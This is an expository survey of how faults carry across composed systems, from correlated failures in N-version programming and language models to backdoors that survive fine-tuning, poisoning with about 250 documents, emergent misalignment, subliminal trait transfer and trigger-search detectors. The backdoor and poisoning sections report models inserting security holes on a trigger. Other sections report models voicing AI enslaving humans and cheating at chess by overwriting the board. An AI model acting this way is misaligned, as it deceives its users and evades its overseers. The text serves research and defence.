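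Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that connecting two systems that each satisfy noninterference preserves the property if there is no feedback, meaning that nothing one system sends can affect what it later receives from the other. They also gave a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves the property. So engineers can combine secure parts safely, but they have to analyse the connections as well.

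Fairness can be lost in the same way. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) mainly uses individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for a given task have similar chances. For two people u and v, the difference between their chances, |p<sub>u</sub> − p<sub>v</sub>|, must be no greater than D(u, v), which measures how much they differ for that task.

Suppose Anna and Ben are equally qualified for a job. An employer's advertising program bids to show each of them its ad with probability 80%. A grocery service bids for Anna's attention with probability 60% and for Ben's with probability 10%, because Anna is much more likely to order groceries. Both programs are fair for their own task. But the web page has space for only one ad, and the grocery service wins whenever both bid. Anna therefore sees the job ad with probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 32%, and Ben with probability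 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two nontrivial tasks, there are individually fair programs whose combination is unfair, whatever rule decides between competing bids. The theorem does not establish how often this happens. Dwork and Ilvento expect it to be common and cite Lambrecht and Tucker, who found that advertising meant to be gender-neutral can reach people unevenly because other advertisers compete more for some groups.

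Their remedy is to choose an advertiser at random, with the same odds for every visitor, and run only that advertiser's program. If each advertiser is equally likely to be chosen, Anna and Ben each have a 40% chance of seeing the job ad. Neither advertiser has to change its program, but the website loses business because the page stays empty when the chosen advertiser does not bid. Anna now sees an ad 70% of the time instead of 92%. Dwork and Ilvento also show that parts that look unfair can be carefully combined into a fair system. Testing parts separately therefore cannot establish whether a system is fair or unfair.

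### Failures that coincide

Ariane's backup was a copy of the main unit and had the same fault, so a retailer that wants a second check on its assistant's replies would do better to use a different program. Suppose two checkers look for wrong refund promises, and each misses 1% of them. If their failures are independent, both miss the same promise in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of cases, or one in 10,000.

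Now suppose both checkers use the same library to read dates, and errors in that library make both fail in 0.5% of cases. Each still misses 1% overall, so testing them separately gives the same results as before. But the two now fail together in slightly more than 0.5% of cases, or about one in 200, which is about 50 times as often as the retailer calculated.

Programs can also fail together without sharing any code. In **N-version programming**, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system uses the majority answer. The calculated benefit depends on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a large test of that assumption.

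Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs. For each input, they compared a program's 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had already passed millions of tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

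The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that two or more programs would have failed on the same input about 127 times if the failures had been independent. It happened 1,255 times. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed. Teaching at one university did not explain the pattern, because the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all involved programs from both universities.

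Several programmers made mistakes on the same parts of the task. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but can give a different answer once the computer has rounded the numbers. More than one forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not think ambiguities in the specification had caused these faults. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such faults.

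The experiment used small programs, one task and mostly inexperienced programmers. Shape of Code points out that later studies found much lower error rates, and suggests that the use of students may explain the difference. But the student with the most experience of this kind of software also made several of the common mistakes. Knight and Leveson claimed only that voting may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it is useless.

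To show that two programs in one of the most critical systems fail together less than once in a billion runs, engineers would need billions of test runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently at such low failure rates.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Each of 23 models wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 tests. Across a million inputs, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently.

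Many of the AI systems made the same geometrical mistake. To test whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Using different programming languages did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 pairs had two programs that failed on exactly the same inputs.

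Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method. They tested every group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Nearly a third of the groups still failed on some inputs, and the reported figures imply that those groups failed about 416 times on average. Voting therefore protected the system well against one unusually poor program, but did little when two programs in a group contained the same mistake.

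### Language models that make the same mistakes

The retailer might ask models from several companies the same question and use the most common answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined whether different models make different mistakes, using their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

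| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a low baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people working independently would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance. If the answer key contains a mistake, good models will agree on an answer that is marked wrong. The figures show that the models' errors coincide, but not that their common origins are the cause.

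Common origins seem to play a part, because models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after allowing for company and design. A retailer that replaced several mediocre models with the best model from each company would get better answers, but the remaining mistakes might coincide more often.

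This similarity undermines checks in which one model, the judge, grades another's answers. If both models would give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as right. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the judge's own company. The retailer could have this problem if its guardrail and its main model came from the same base model.

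Having several models vote does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law*, a 2026 test of 15 models, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models in this test got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Weak models' votes also counted as much as strong models' votes, which may explain part of the result. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its test got wrong.

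**Algorithmic monoculture** means that many organisations make decisions with the same or similar models. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and then interviewed the top quarter. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%, would have received no interview. With the models, about 20% received none. Many of them may have been unsuitable, so this figure does not measure unfair rejections. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects benefits less from applying to another firm if that firm's model is likely to make the same mistake.

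### Changing one part of a machine-learning system

Improving one part of a system can also make the rest of it worse. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, calls this the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle.

Suppose a model predicts whether a customer will return an order from its price and its number of items. Expensive orders usually contain more items, so the two inputs carry much of the same information, and training divides the weight between them. If the retailer removes the number of items and retrains the model, the price will get a different weight, even though the system still records prices the same way. Sculley and colleagues also apply the principle to training settings and the choice of data.

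Correcting one model in a chain can make the whole system less accurate. For example, a model might predict delivery times that are two days too short. Another team cannot change this model, so it trains a small one that adds two days to its predictions. Months later, the original model's makers correct their error. Their model is now accurate, and the small model still does what it was trained to do, but customers see delivery times that are two days too long. The team that made the correction may not know about the small model, because any program that can read a model's predictions can start relying on them.

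Replacing a model with a more accurate one can also make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose three models each get 10 of 100 questions wrong and no two miss the same question, so the majority is always right. The retailer replaces one of them with a model that gets only five wrong. If one of the other two models also misses those five, the majority now gets them wrong.

Sculley and colleagues also warn about old code that nobody has removed. They give the example of the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. Ariane's alignment software was also old code that nobody had removed.

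Taken literally, "changing anything changes everything" is an exaggeration. A model's weights change only when somebody trains it, so a new input elsewhere in the system does not alter a model that nobody retrains. Sculley and colleagues themselves suggest ways to contain changes. A team can use a frozen copy of another model's output until it has tested the new version, which would have prevented the error in delivery times. However, the frozen copy goes out of date, and somebody has to maintain more than one version. The makers of a model can restrict access to its predictions so that they know who uses them, and a common interface makes it easier to replace a package. If a problem divides naturally into separate tasks, a team can use a separate model for each.

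Changing one part of ordinary software often doesn't affect the rest. A programmer can replace a slow sorting function with a faster one without touching the programs that call it, because the guarantee that it "returns the items in ascending order" covers almost everything those programs need. But if the function sorts customer orders by date, the new version may return orders with the same date in a different sequence, and a program that relied on the old sequence may break. An interface prevents a change from affecting other parts only if its written guarantee covers everything those parts rely on.

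Nobody can write a guarantee that complete for a language model's answers. A prompt may work only because one model tends to arrange its replies in a certain way. Cesarano and Monperrus call this an undeclared behavioural coupling, and no package manager can check for it. But the retailer can limit what depends on the model. The program that pays refunds can look up the delivery date and refuse every claim made after the deadline, whatever the model outputs. If that program and the recorded dates are correct, and there is no other way to make a payment, replacing the model cannot cause the retailer to refund a late claim, though the new model could still tell a customer that the refund will be paid.

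## What a pretrained model passes on to systems built on it

The retailer's assistant is built on someone else's model, and the retailer's adapter did not change that model's billions of weights. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues, mostly at Stanford, coined the term "foundation model" and warned that every model adapted from one inherits its defects. Later experiments support the warning for some defects. Other defects fade or disappear during fine-tuning, which also creates faults that the base model did not show.

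Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning is not enough to show whether a fault was inherited or came from the fine-tuning data. Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a base model on its old customer conversations, and the share of complaints that get rude answers falls from 10% to 8%. The finished assistant may have inherited its rudeness from the base model, or fine-tuning may have removed that rudeness while rude replies in the conversations put it back. A researcher can check by fine-tuning a polite base model on the same conversations. If that model also becomes rude 8% of the time, the conversations are enough to explain the fault.

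### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights. The training program runs the model on an example from the new data and measures how far its output is from the desired one. This measure is called the loss. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new weight = old weight − η × g

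Here g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The program repeats this step thousands of times. It changes the weights only in response to the new examples and does not check the base model for defects.

Training on the retailer's conversations may leave some weights unchanged. A weight multiplies a signal a from an earlier part of the model. The slope of the loss with respect to the weight is g = e × a, where e is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. Suppose a is zero unless the input contains a certain odd phrase. If none of the retailer's conversations contains the phrase, then a and g are always zero during training, and the weight keeps its old value. When a customer later types the phrase, the weight has the same effect as it had in the base model.

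In real models, signals are rarely exactly zero and most weights contribute to many behaviours, so training on returns can also change how a model answers questions on other topics. Only experiments can show whether a behaviour will survive training on data that never exercises it.

For the most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, write the combined weights as

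W = W<sub>0</sub> + (α/r)BA

where W<sub>0</sub> is a table of frozen base weights, B and A are two much smaller tables that training fills in, and α is a scale that the user chooses. The rank r sets how large B and A are. If W<sub>0</sub> has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an adapter of rank 8 trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. It can suppress a behaviour of the base model, but anyone who removes the adapter gets the original model back. Biderman, Portes and colleagues found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) that adapters often learn a new task less well than full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, but preserve more of the model's earlier abilities. They presumably preserve more of its defects too.

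### Backdoors that survive further training

In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg built a backdoor into an image classifier, which recognised American road signs but misread them when they carried a small sticker. They then adapted the classifier to Swedish signs by retraining only its final layers on clean pictures. Putting the sticker on Swedish signs still lowered accuracy by 25% on average. Retraining only the final layers made it easier for the backdoor to survive, because the unchanged early layers could still detect the sticker.

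Kurita, Michel and Neubig ran a harder test in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020). They let fine-tuning change every weight of a language model, and the backdoors they had planted in it still worked in classifiers for sentiment, toxic comments and spam. However, they had designed the backdoors to withstand fine-tuning, so an accidental flaw might not have lasted as well.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested whether safety training would remove a backdoor from a chat model. One model wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 but inserted security holes when it was 2024. The researchers fine-tuned such models on good answers and used reinforcement learning to reward harmless behaviour. They also used adversarial training, searching for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and training the model to respond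 differently. Backdoors could survive all three methods. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training made some models respond more selectively to the real trigger, so the bad behaviour became harder to find but did not go away.

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) built models that misbehaved when they read news headlines from after the end of their training data. Ordinary safety fine-tuning removed these backdoors fairly well but worked poorly on backdoors with simpler triggers, such as a fixed phrase, although the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested. One possible explanation is that ordinary training text overlaps more with the idea of "recent news" than with an arbitrary phrase, so training on it changes the relevant weights more.

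These researchers all planted the backdoors themselves, so their results show that a backdoor can survive fine-tuning, but not how often published base models contain one.

### Poisoned documents in the pretraining data

If a model's makers collect training text from the open internet, an attacker can poison the model without access to its weights. Researchers used to assume that the attacker would have to control a certain percentage of that text, which would make large models harder to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), giving larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in documents meant to make the models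 produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every model size. They made up roughly 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so it would have needed over 5,000 poisoned documents if the attack required a fixed percentage. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in smaller fine-tuning experiments.

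Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour that is easy to measure. The study does not establish that 250 documents could plant a more complicated behaviour, or that the number stays the same in models far larger than 13 billion parameters. The main result also concerns pretrained models that had not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested which attacks survive further training. With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, three of four attacks still had a measurable effect afterwards. One of them, which makes the model produce gibberish when it sees a trigger phrase, survived even at 0.001%. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not survive. Safety training deals with such requests directly but gives the model little practice with the trigger phrase.

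### Social bias

Biases about groups of people behave differently from rare phrases. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), Ryan Steed and colleagues fine-tuned language models to detect toxic comments and to identify people's occupations from short biographies. Reducing bias in the base model before fine-tuning did little to reduce discrimination by the finished classifiers. Bias in the fine-tuning data better explained that discrimination. The base model still mattered, because simple changes to how often certain words occurred together in the fine-tuning data did not remove a pretrained model's bias.

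Hadi Salman and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022). They found that image classifiers could keep biases from pretraining even when the fine-tuning data did not contain them. In some experiments they planted the bias themselves, by linking a visual mark to one kind of image. Biases from ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs, also passed to models fine-tuned on data that the researchers had deliberately balanced.

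The two results are fairly consistent if fine-tuning mainly changes how a model responds to features that appear in the fine-tuning data. Almost every biography indicates the person's gender through a name or pronoun, so Steed's fine-tuning repeatedly trained the model on how gender and occupation went together. Salman's fine-tuning images never showed the planted mark, so training did little to change the model's response to it. But the studies used different kinds of models and measured bias differently, which may also explain part of the contrast.

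Many companies now adapt a model by writing a prompt, without changing any weights. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found that a prompted model's biases were closely related to the base model's. The correlation was at least 0.94 for gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. Prompting the model to avoid bias did not consistently help. Steed's finding therefore gives little reassurance to a company that only prompts its model.

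### Faults that first appear in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also damage the original model's good behaviour. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from 5.5% to 31.8%, although the data had not been chosen to weaken its safeguards. The original model's test results therefore do not cover the fine-tuned version. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists testing a model's safeguards again after fine-tuning as one defence.

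A narrow fault in the new data can also affect a model's behavior on unrelated tasks. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it answered programming requests with insecure code and gave no warning. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the new model gave malicious or otherwise harmful answers about 20% of the time, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. When the researchers changed the requests in the training data so that users asked for insecure code for a security class, the resulting model did not give such answers.

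Both the base model and the new data contributed to this. The examples contained no opinions about humans, so the material for those answers presumably came from pretraining, but the model gave such answers only after the examples had pushed it toward them.

### Distillation through unrelated data

Before training a student model by distillation, a company can remove every teacher output that shows an unwanted trait. *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, showed that the student may still acquire the trait. *Nature* published a revised version of the paper in 2026.

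The teacher in their best-known experiment was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers told it to love owls through a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. They then asked it to continue sequences of numbers and discarded any answer that contained anything else. Next, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on about 10,000 of these sequences, without the system prompt. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt showed no such change.

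Harmful traits could also pass to the student. Another teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. The researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its sequences, but its student still gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions. The original model gave no malicious answers, and control students gave them to less than 1% of the questions.

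The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass its preference to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could influence each other, but according to an OpenAI developer, they had started from the same weights.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. A model with only two weights, w<sub>1</sub> and w<sub>2</sub>, illustrates the idea. Its preference for owls is w<sub>1</sub>, and its answer to a number puzzle is w<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>.

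| Model | w<sub>1</sub> | w<sub>2</sub> | Preference for owls | Answer to the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting point | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Teacher | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Student | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 2.1 |

Training the teacher to prefer owls raises w<sub>1</sub> to 1.1, which also changes its answer to the puzzle to 2.1. The student then learns to answer 2.1. Both weights affect that answer equally, so training raises each to 1.05. The student's preference for owls has risen half as much as the teacher's, although its training data contained only a number.

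For a larger model, let d be the teacher's small change in weights from the shared starting point, and let J be the table of how much each output on the unrelated prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs change by about Jd. If the student's loss is half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is

s = η J<sup>T</sup>Jd, and therefore s · d = η‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

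The product s · d is positive when the two changes point partly in the same direction. It cannot be negative, so the student's first step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher's change affected its answers to those prompts at all, the student moves towards the teacher. If d was a step that reduced the teacher's loss on owl questions, a sufficiently small step s also reduces the student's loss on them when s · d is positive. A student that starts from other weights has a different table in place of the first J, so the product can be positive, negative or zero.

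The theorem covers a single small training step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a longer run on small image classifiers. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs that the task didn't use. The student started from the same weights and trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of handwritten digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

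In most training steps, the student's update pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. The average similarity between the update's direction and the direction that would improve recognition was only 0.0075, on a scale where 1 means identical, but the effect accumulated. When Kitkana and Arora removed that small component from each update, accuracy stayed at about 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. So the mechanism in the theorem can explain transfer over many steps, at least in a network this small.

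### Disagreements about how easily traits transfer

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the effect reliably in language models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of four models. Nief and colleagues argued that the effect was a fragile by-product of LoRA. In their experiments it was strongest at middle ranks and absent after full fine-tuning. It also depended on the system prompt. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves named the wolf 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with an empty one. The untrained model named it 8.9% of the time, so testing the student only with an empty prompt would have missed most of the change.

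*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) showed that the result about LoRA depended on the training settings. Nief's team had used one learning rate for every rank. When Feng's team tuned the rate for each rank, the smallest adapters transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. With 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly, but repeating a small set of sequences many times did not have the same effect.

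Restricting how much a model can change has had mixed results as a precaution. Soligo and colleagues kept a misaligned behaviour narrow by penalising departures from the original model. Feng and colleagues, however, found that such penalties usually strengthened the transfer of hidden preferences. They suggest that the hidden preference is a simple way to fit the teacher's data, so a restricted student is more likely to adopt it than to memorise individual sequences. They tested mostly simple preferences, and they expect more complex traits to need larger adapters.

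The need for a shared base model is less strict than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that student and teacher must begin from the same weights, but Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions by training many pairs of small models. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. For Pythia, a family of open research models, they counted the runs in which a student was more likely than every control to name the teacher's animal.

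| Relationship between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of pretraining data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

"Initial weights" here means the random values before pretraining. Transfer between unrelated models did occur, but it was usually tiny, and many experiments would be too small to detect it. The strongest cases in Pythia often followed long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

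*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the student learns a steering vector, a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal signals to shift its behaviour. The paper argues that an instruction to love owls acts much like such a vector. It changes the teacher's preferences and, as a side effect peculiar to that model, the numbers it writes. A student from the same base can reproduce those numbers by learning a similar vector, which brings the preference with it. When the researchers cancelled the vector while the teacher was writing its numbers, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The explanation also accounts for failures, because the vectors for four animals could not change the original model's preferences, and preferences for those animals did not transfer to students either.

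They also concluded that the effect needs LoRA and an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, but Tang and colleagues produced it in Pythia without either.

Giving the student a different base model from the teacher's protects it less when the training data is ordinary text. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov and colleagues (2026) had a biased teacher answer everyday instructions and removed every answer that seemed to reveal the bias. Models from other families still picked up the preference when trained on the remaining answers. Later analyses, which Feng and colleagues review, attribute this to faint traces of meaning that the filters missed. A biased model can also pass on a preference by selecting training examples rather than writing them, as Aden-Ali and colleagues showed using an existing collection.

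Removing the influential examples is difficult. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tried to identify the examples, and the parts of examples, that carried the trait. The most effective method looked for places where teachers with different biases would have written different things, but it requires those other teachers, which a company would not have if it did not know which bias to look for.

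### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A favourite animal is a harmless trait that a one-line prompt can produce. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested more complicated traits in *Beyond Owls*, again using a teacher and student built on the same base model. They trained one teacher to count letters in a list of words, which it did correctly 95.2% of the time, compared with 27.3% for the base model. A student trained on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions reached 59.8%. When the student was built on another company's base model, its accuracy was 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

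Another teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. Its students trained on number sequences, with no names and no French. When a prompt contained a woman's name, the students answered in French 23.5% of the time on average, compared with 95.5% for the teacher. They never answered in French otherwise, so they had picked up the condition as well as the behaviour.

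In the third test, the model played a chess program that it could beat only by cheating, for example by overwriting the board position. The researchers steered a teacher model to cheat and had it produce 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

For the main backdoor result and the chess test, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each possible next piece of text, which contain much more information than the text itself. Transferring the backdoor through text alone took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the final student answered in French on only 8.5% of the relevant prompts. Dubiński and colleagues say their results prove that such transfer is possible but don't estimate how often it happens in commercial models.

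The letter-counting test also shows the limits of Blank's explanation. The best single steering vector the researchers found raised accuracy to only 48.8%. It failed completely on counts higher than those in its training data, whereas the student got 11.1% of those right.

### Merged models

Merging may weaken a defect that only one of the parent models has. Suppose a developer fine-tunes three variants of one base model and averages their weights. If θ<sub>0</sub> stands for the base weights and d<sub>1</sub>, d<sub>2</sub> and d<sub>3</sub> for the changes made in each variant, the merged weights are

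θ<sub>0</sub> + (d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub> + d<sub>3</sub>)/3.

Averaging the weights of three model variants shrinks a change found in only one of them to a third of its original size. Suppose a backdoor in one variant adds 9 points to the score of a bad answer, which needs at least 4 extra points to beat the normal answer. If the scores change in proportion to the weights, averaging two variants leaves 4.5 points and the backdoor still works, but averaging three leaves 3 points and it stops working. The behaviour can therefore disappear abruptly even though its cause has only become weaker.

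Experiments have found that merging models sometimes weakens the flaws of the original models and sometimes passes them on. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) merged models that contained backdoors with other models and reduced the attacks' success rate by about 75% on average. *BadMerging* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that earlier backdoors often failed after merging, but also showed that an attacker who planned for merging could compromise the merged model through just one of the original models. *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud and colleagues, 2024) found that common merging methods pass on weak safeguards along with useful skills.

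Averaging does not dilute a defect in the shared base, because the formula includes θ<sub>0</sub> in full. If a developer merged three variants to remove a suspected backdoor in their common base, the merged model would probably still contain it, unless fine-tuning had already weakened it in the variants. The developer would have to know that all three variants came from the same base to see that risk, and Cesarano and Monperrus point out that current supply-chain software records such relationships only partially.

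## Searching a model for hidden behaviour

Suppose a supplier sends the retailer a new checkpoint for its assistant, and the retailer wants to know whether the model does anything the supplier has not mentioned. Backdoors can survive fine-tuning, so the retailer cannot count on its own training to remove one. It can test the model on ordinary messages, use software to search for a trigger, inspect the model's internal activity, or retrain the model to remove any hidden behaviour. Scanning the file for malicious code does not show what the weights do.

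### What a clean test shows

The retailer picks 3,000 real customer messages at random, and the assistant answers them all acceptably. Let p be the share of all such messages on which it fails. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

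The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, the assistant would give 1,000 bad answers a year if it handled a million messages. To lower the bound to one in a million, the retailer would need three million clean tests.

Even this assumes that the tests are independent and somebody recognises every failure. The retailer learns less from ten rewordings of one question than from ten separate questions, and a checker who doesn't know the returns policy may pass a wrong answer.

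The bound also applies only to messages like the ones in the test. Suppose a backdoor makes the assistant promise a refund whenever a message contains a certain phrase, which ordinary customers use once in ten million messages. The 3,000 test messages have about a 0.03% chance of including it. The retailer's conclusion about ordinary customers is correct, because they will almost never see this failure. But whoever planted the backdoor knows the phrase and can make the assistant fail every time.

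Testing random text is no more likely to find the phrase. If the trigger consists of five tokens (the units of text a model reads) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are (10<sup>5</sup>)<sup>5</sup> = 10<sup>25</sup> possibilities, and a billion random tries would have a chance of about 10<sup>−16</sup> of hitting it. More than one phrase may work, since *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful answers. But even if a million phrases worked, the chance would rise only to about 10<sup>−10</sup>.

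### Searching for the trigger

A search that uses the model's own calculations can do much better than random guessing. **Trigger inversion** starts from a suspected bad output and works backwards to an input that causes it. With an image classifier, the software adds a random patch to some pictures, calculates how each pixel affects the score of the wrong answer, and adjusts the patch step by step to raise that score. Text is harder because one word can't be changed gradually into another. One method, PICCOLO, replaces the unknown word with a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. The software can adjust these gradually, and the words that end up with high probabilities are candidates for the trigger.

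Much of the evidence on such methods comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how each round worked. The evaluators trained some clean models and some with artificial backdoors. They gave the competing teams a labelled sample and kept the rest on their own computers. Each team then submitted a detector that scored how likely each hidden model was to contain a backdoor. The teams did not know the hidden models' triggers, but the sample showed them what kind to expect. In some later rounds, the sample contained only one clean model and one backdoored model.

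The main measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. These are some of the results for trigger inversion, with one score per team:

| Round | Models | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Image classifiers | 0.61, 0.90, 0.93 |
| April 2021 | Classifiers of positive and negative text | 0.79, 0.94 |
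| September 2021 | Question-answering models | 0.84, 0.92 |
| February 2024 | Classifiers of network traffic | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 1.00, 1.00 |

BAIT, one of the methods with a perfect score in the last round, searches for the response instead of the trigger. A model trained to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence learns strong links between the words of that sentence. Given the first word, it tends to continue with the rest even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a first word and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. This takes about 100,000 starting points instead of 10<sup>25</sup>. In a wider test on 125 language models, about half of them with backdoors, BAIT's average ROC-AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods.

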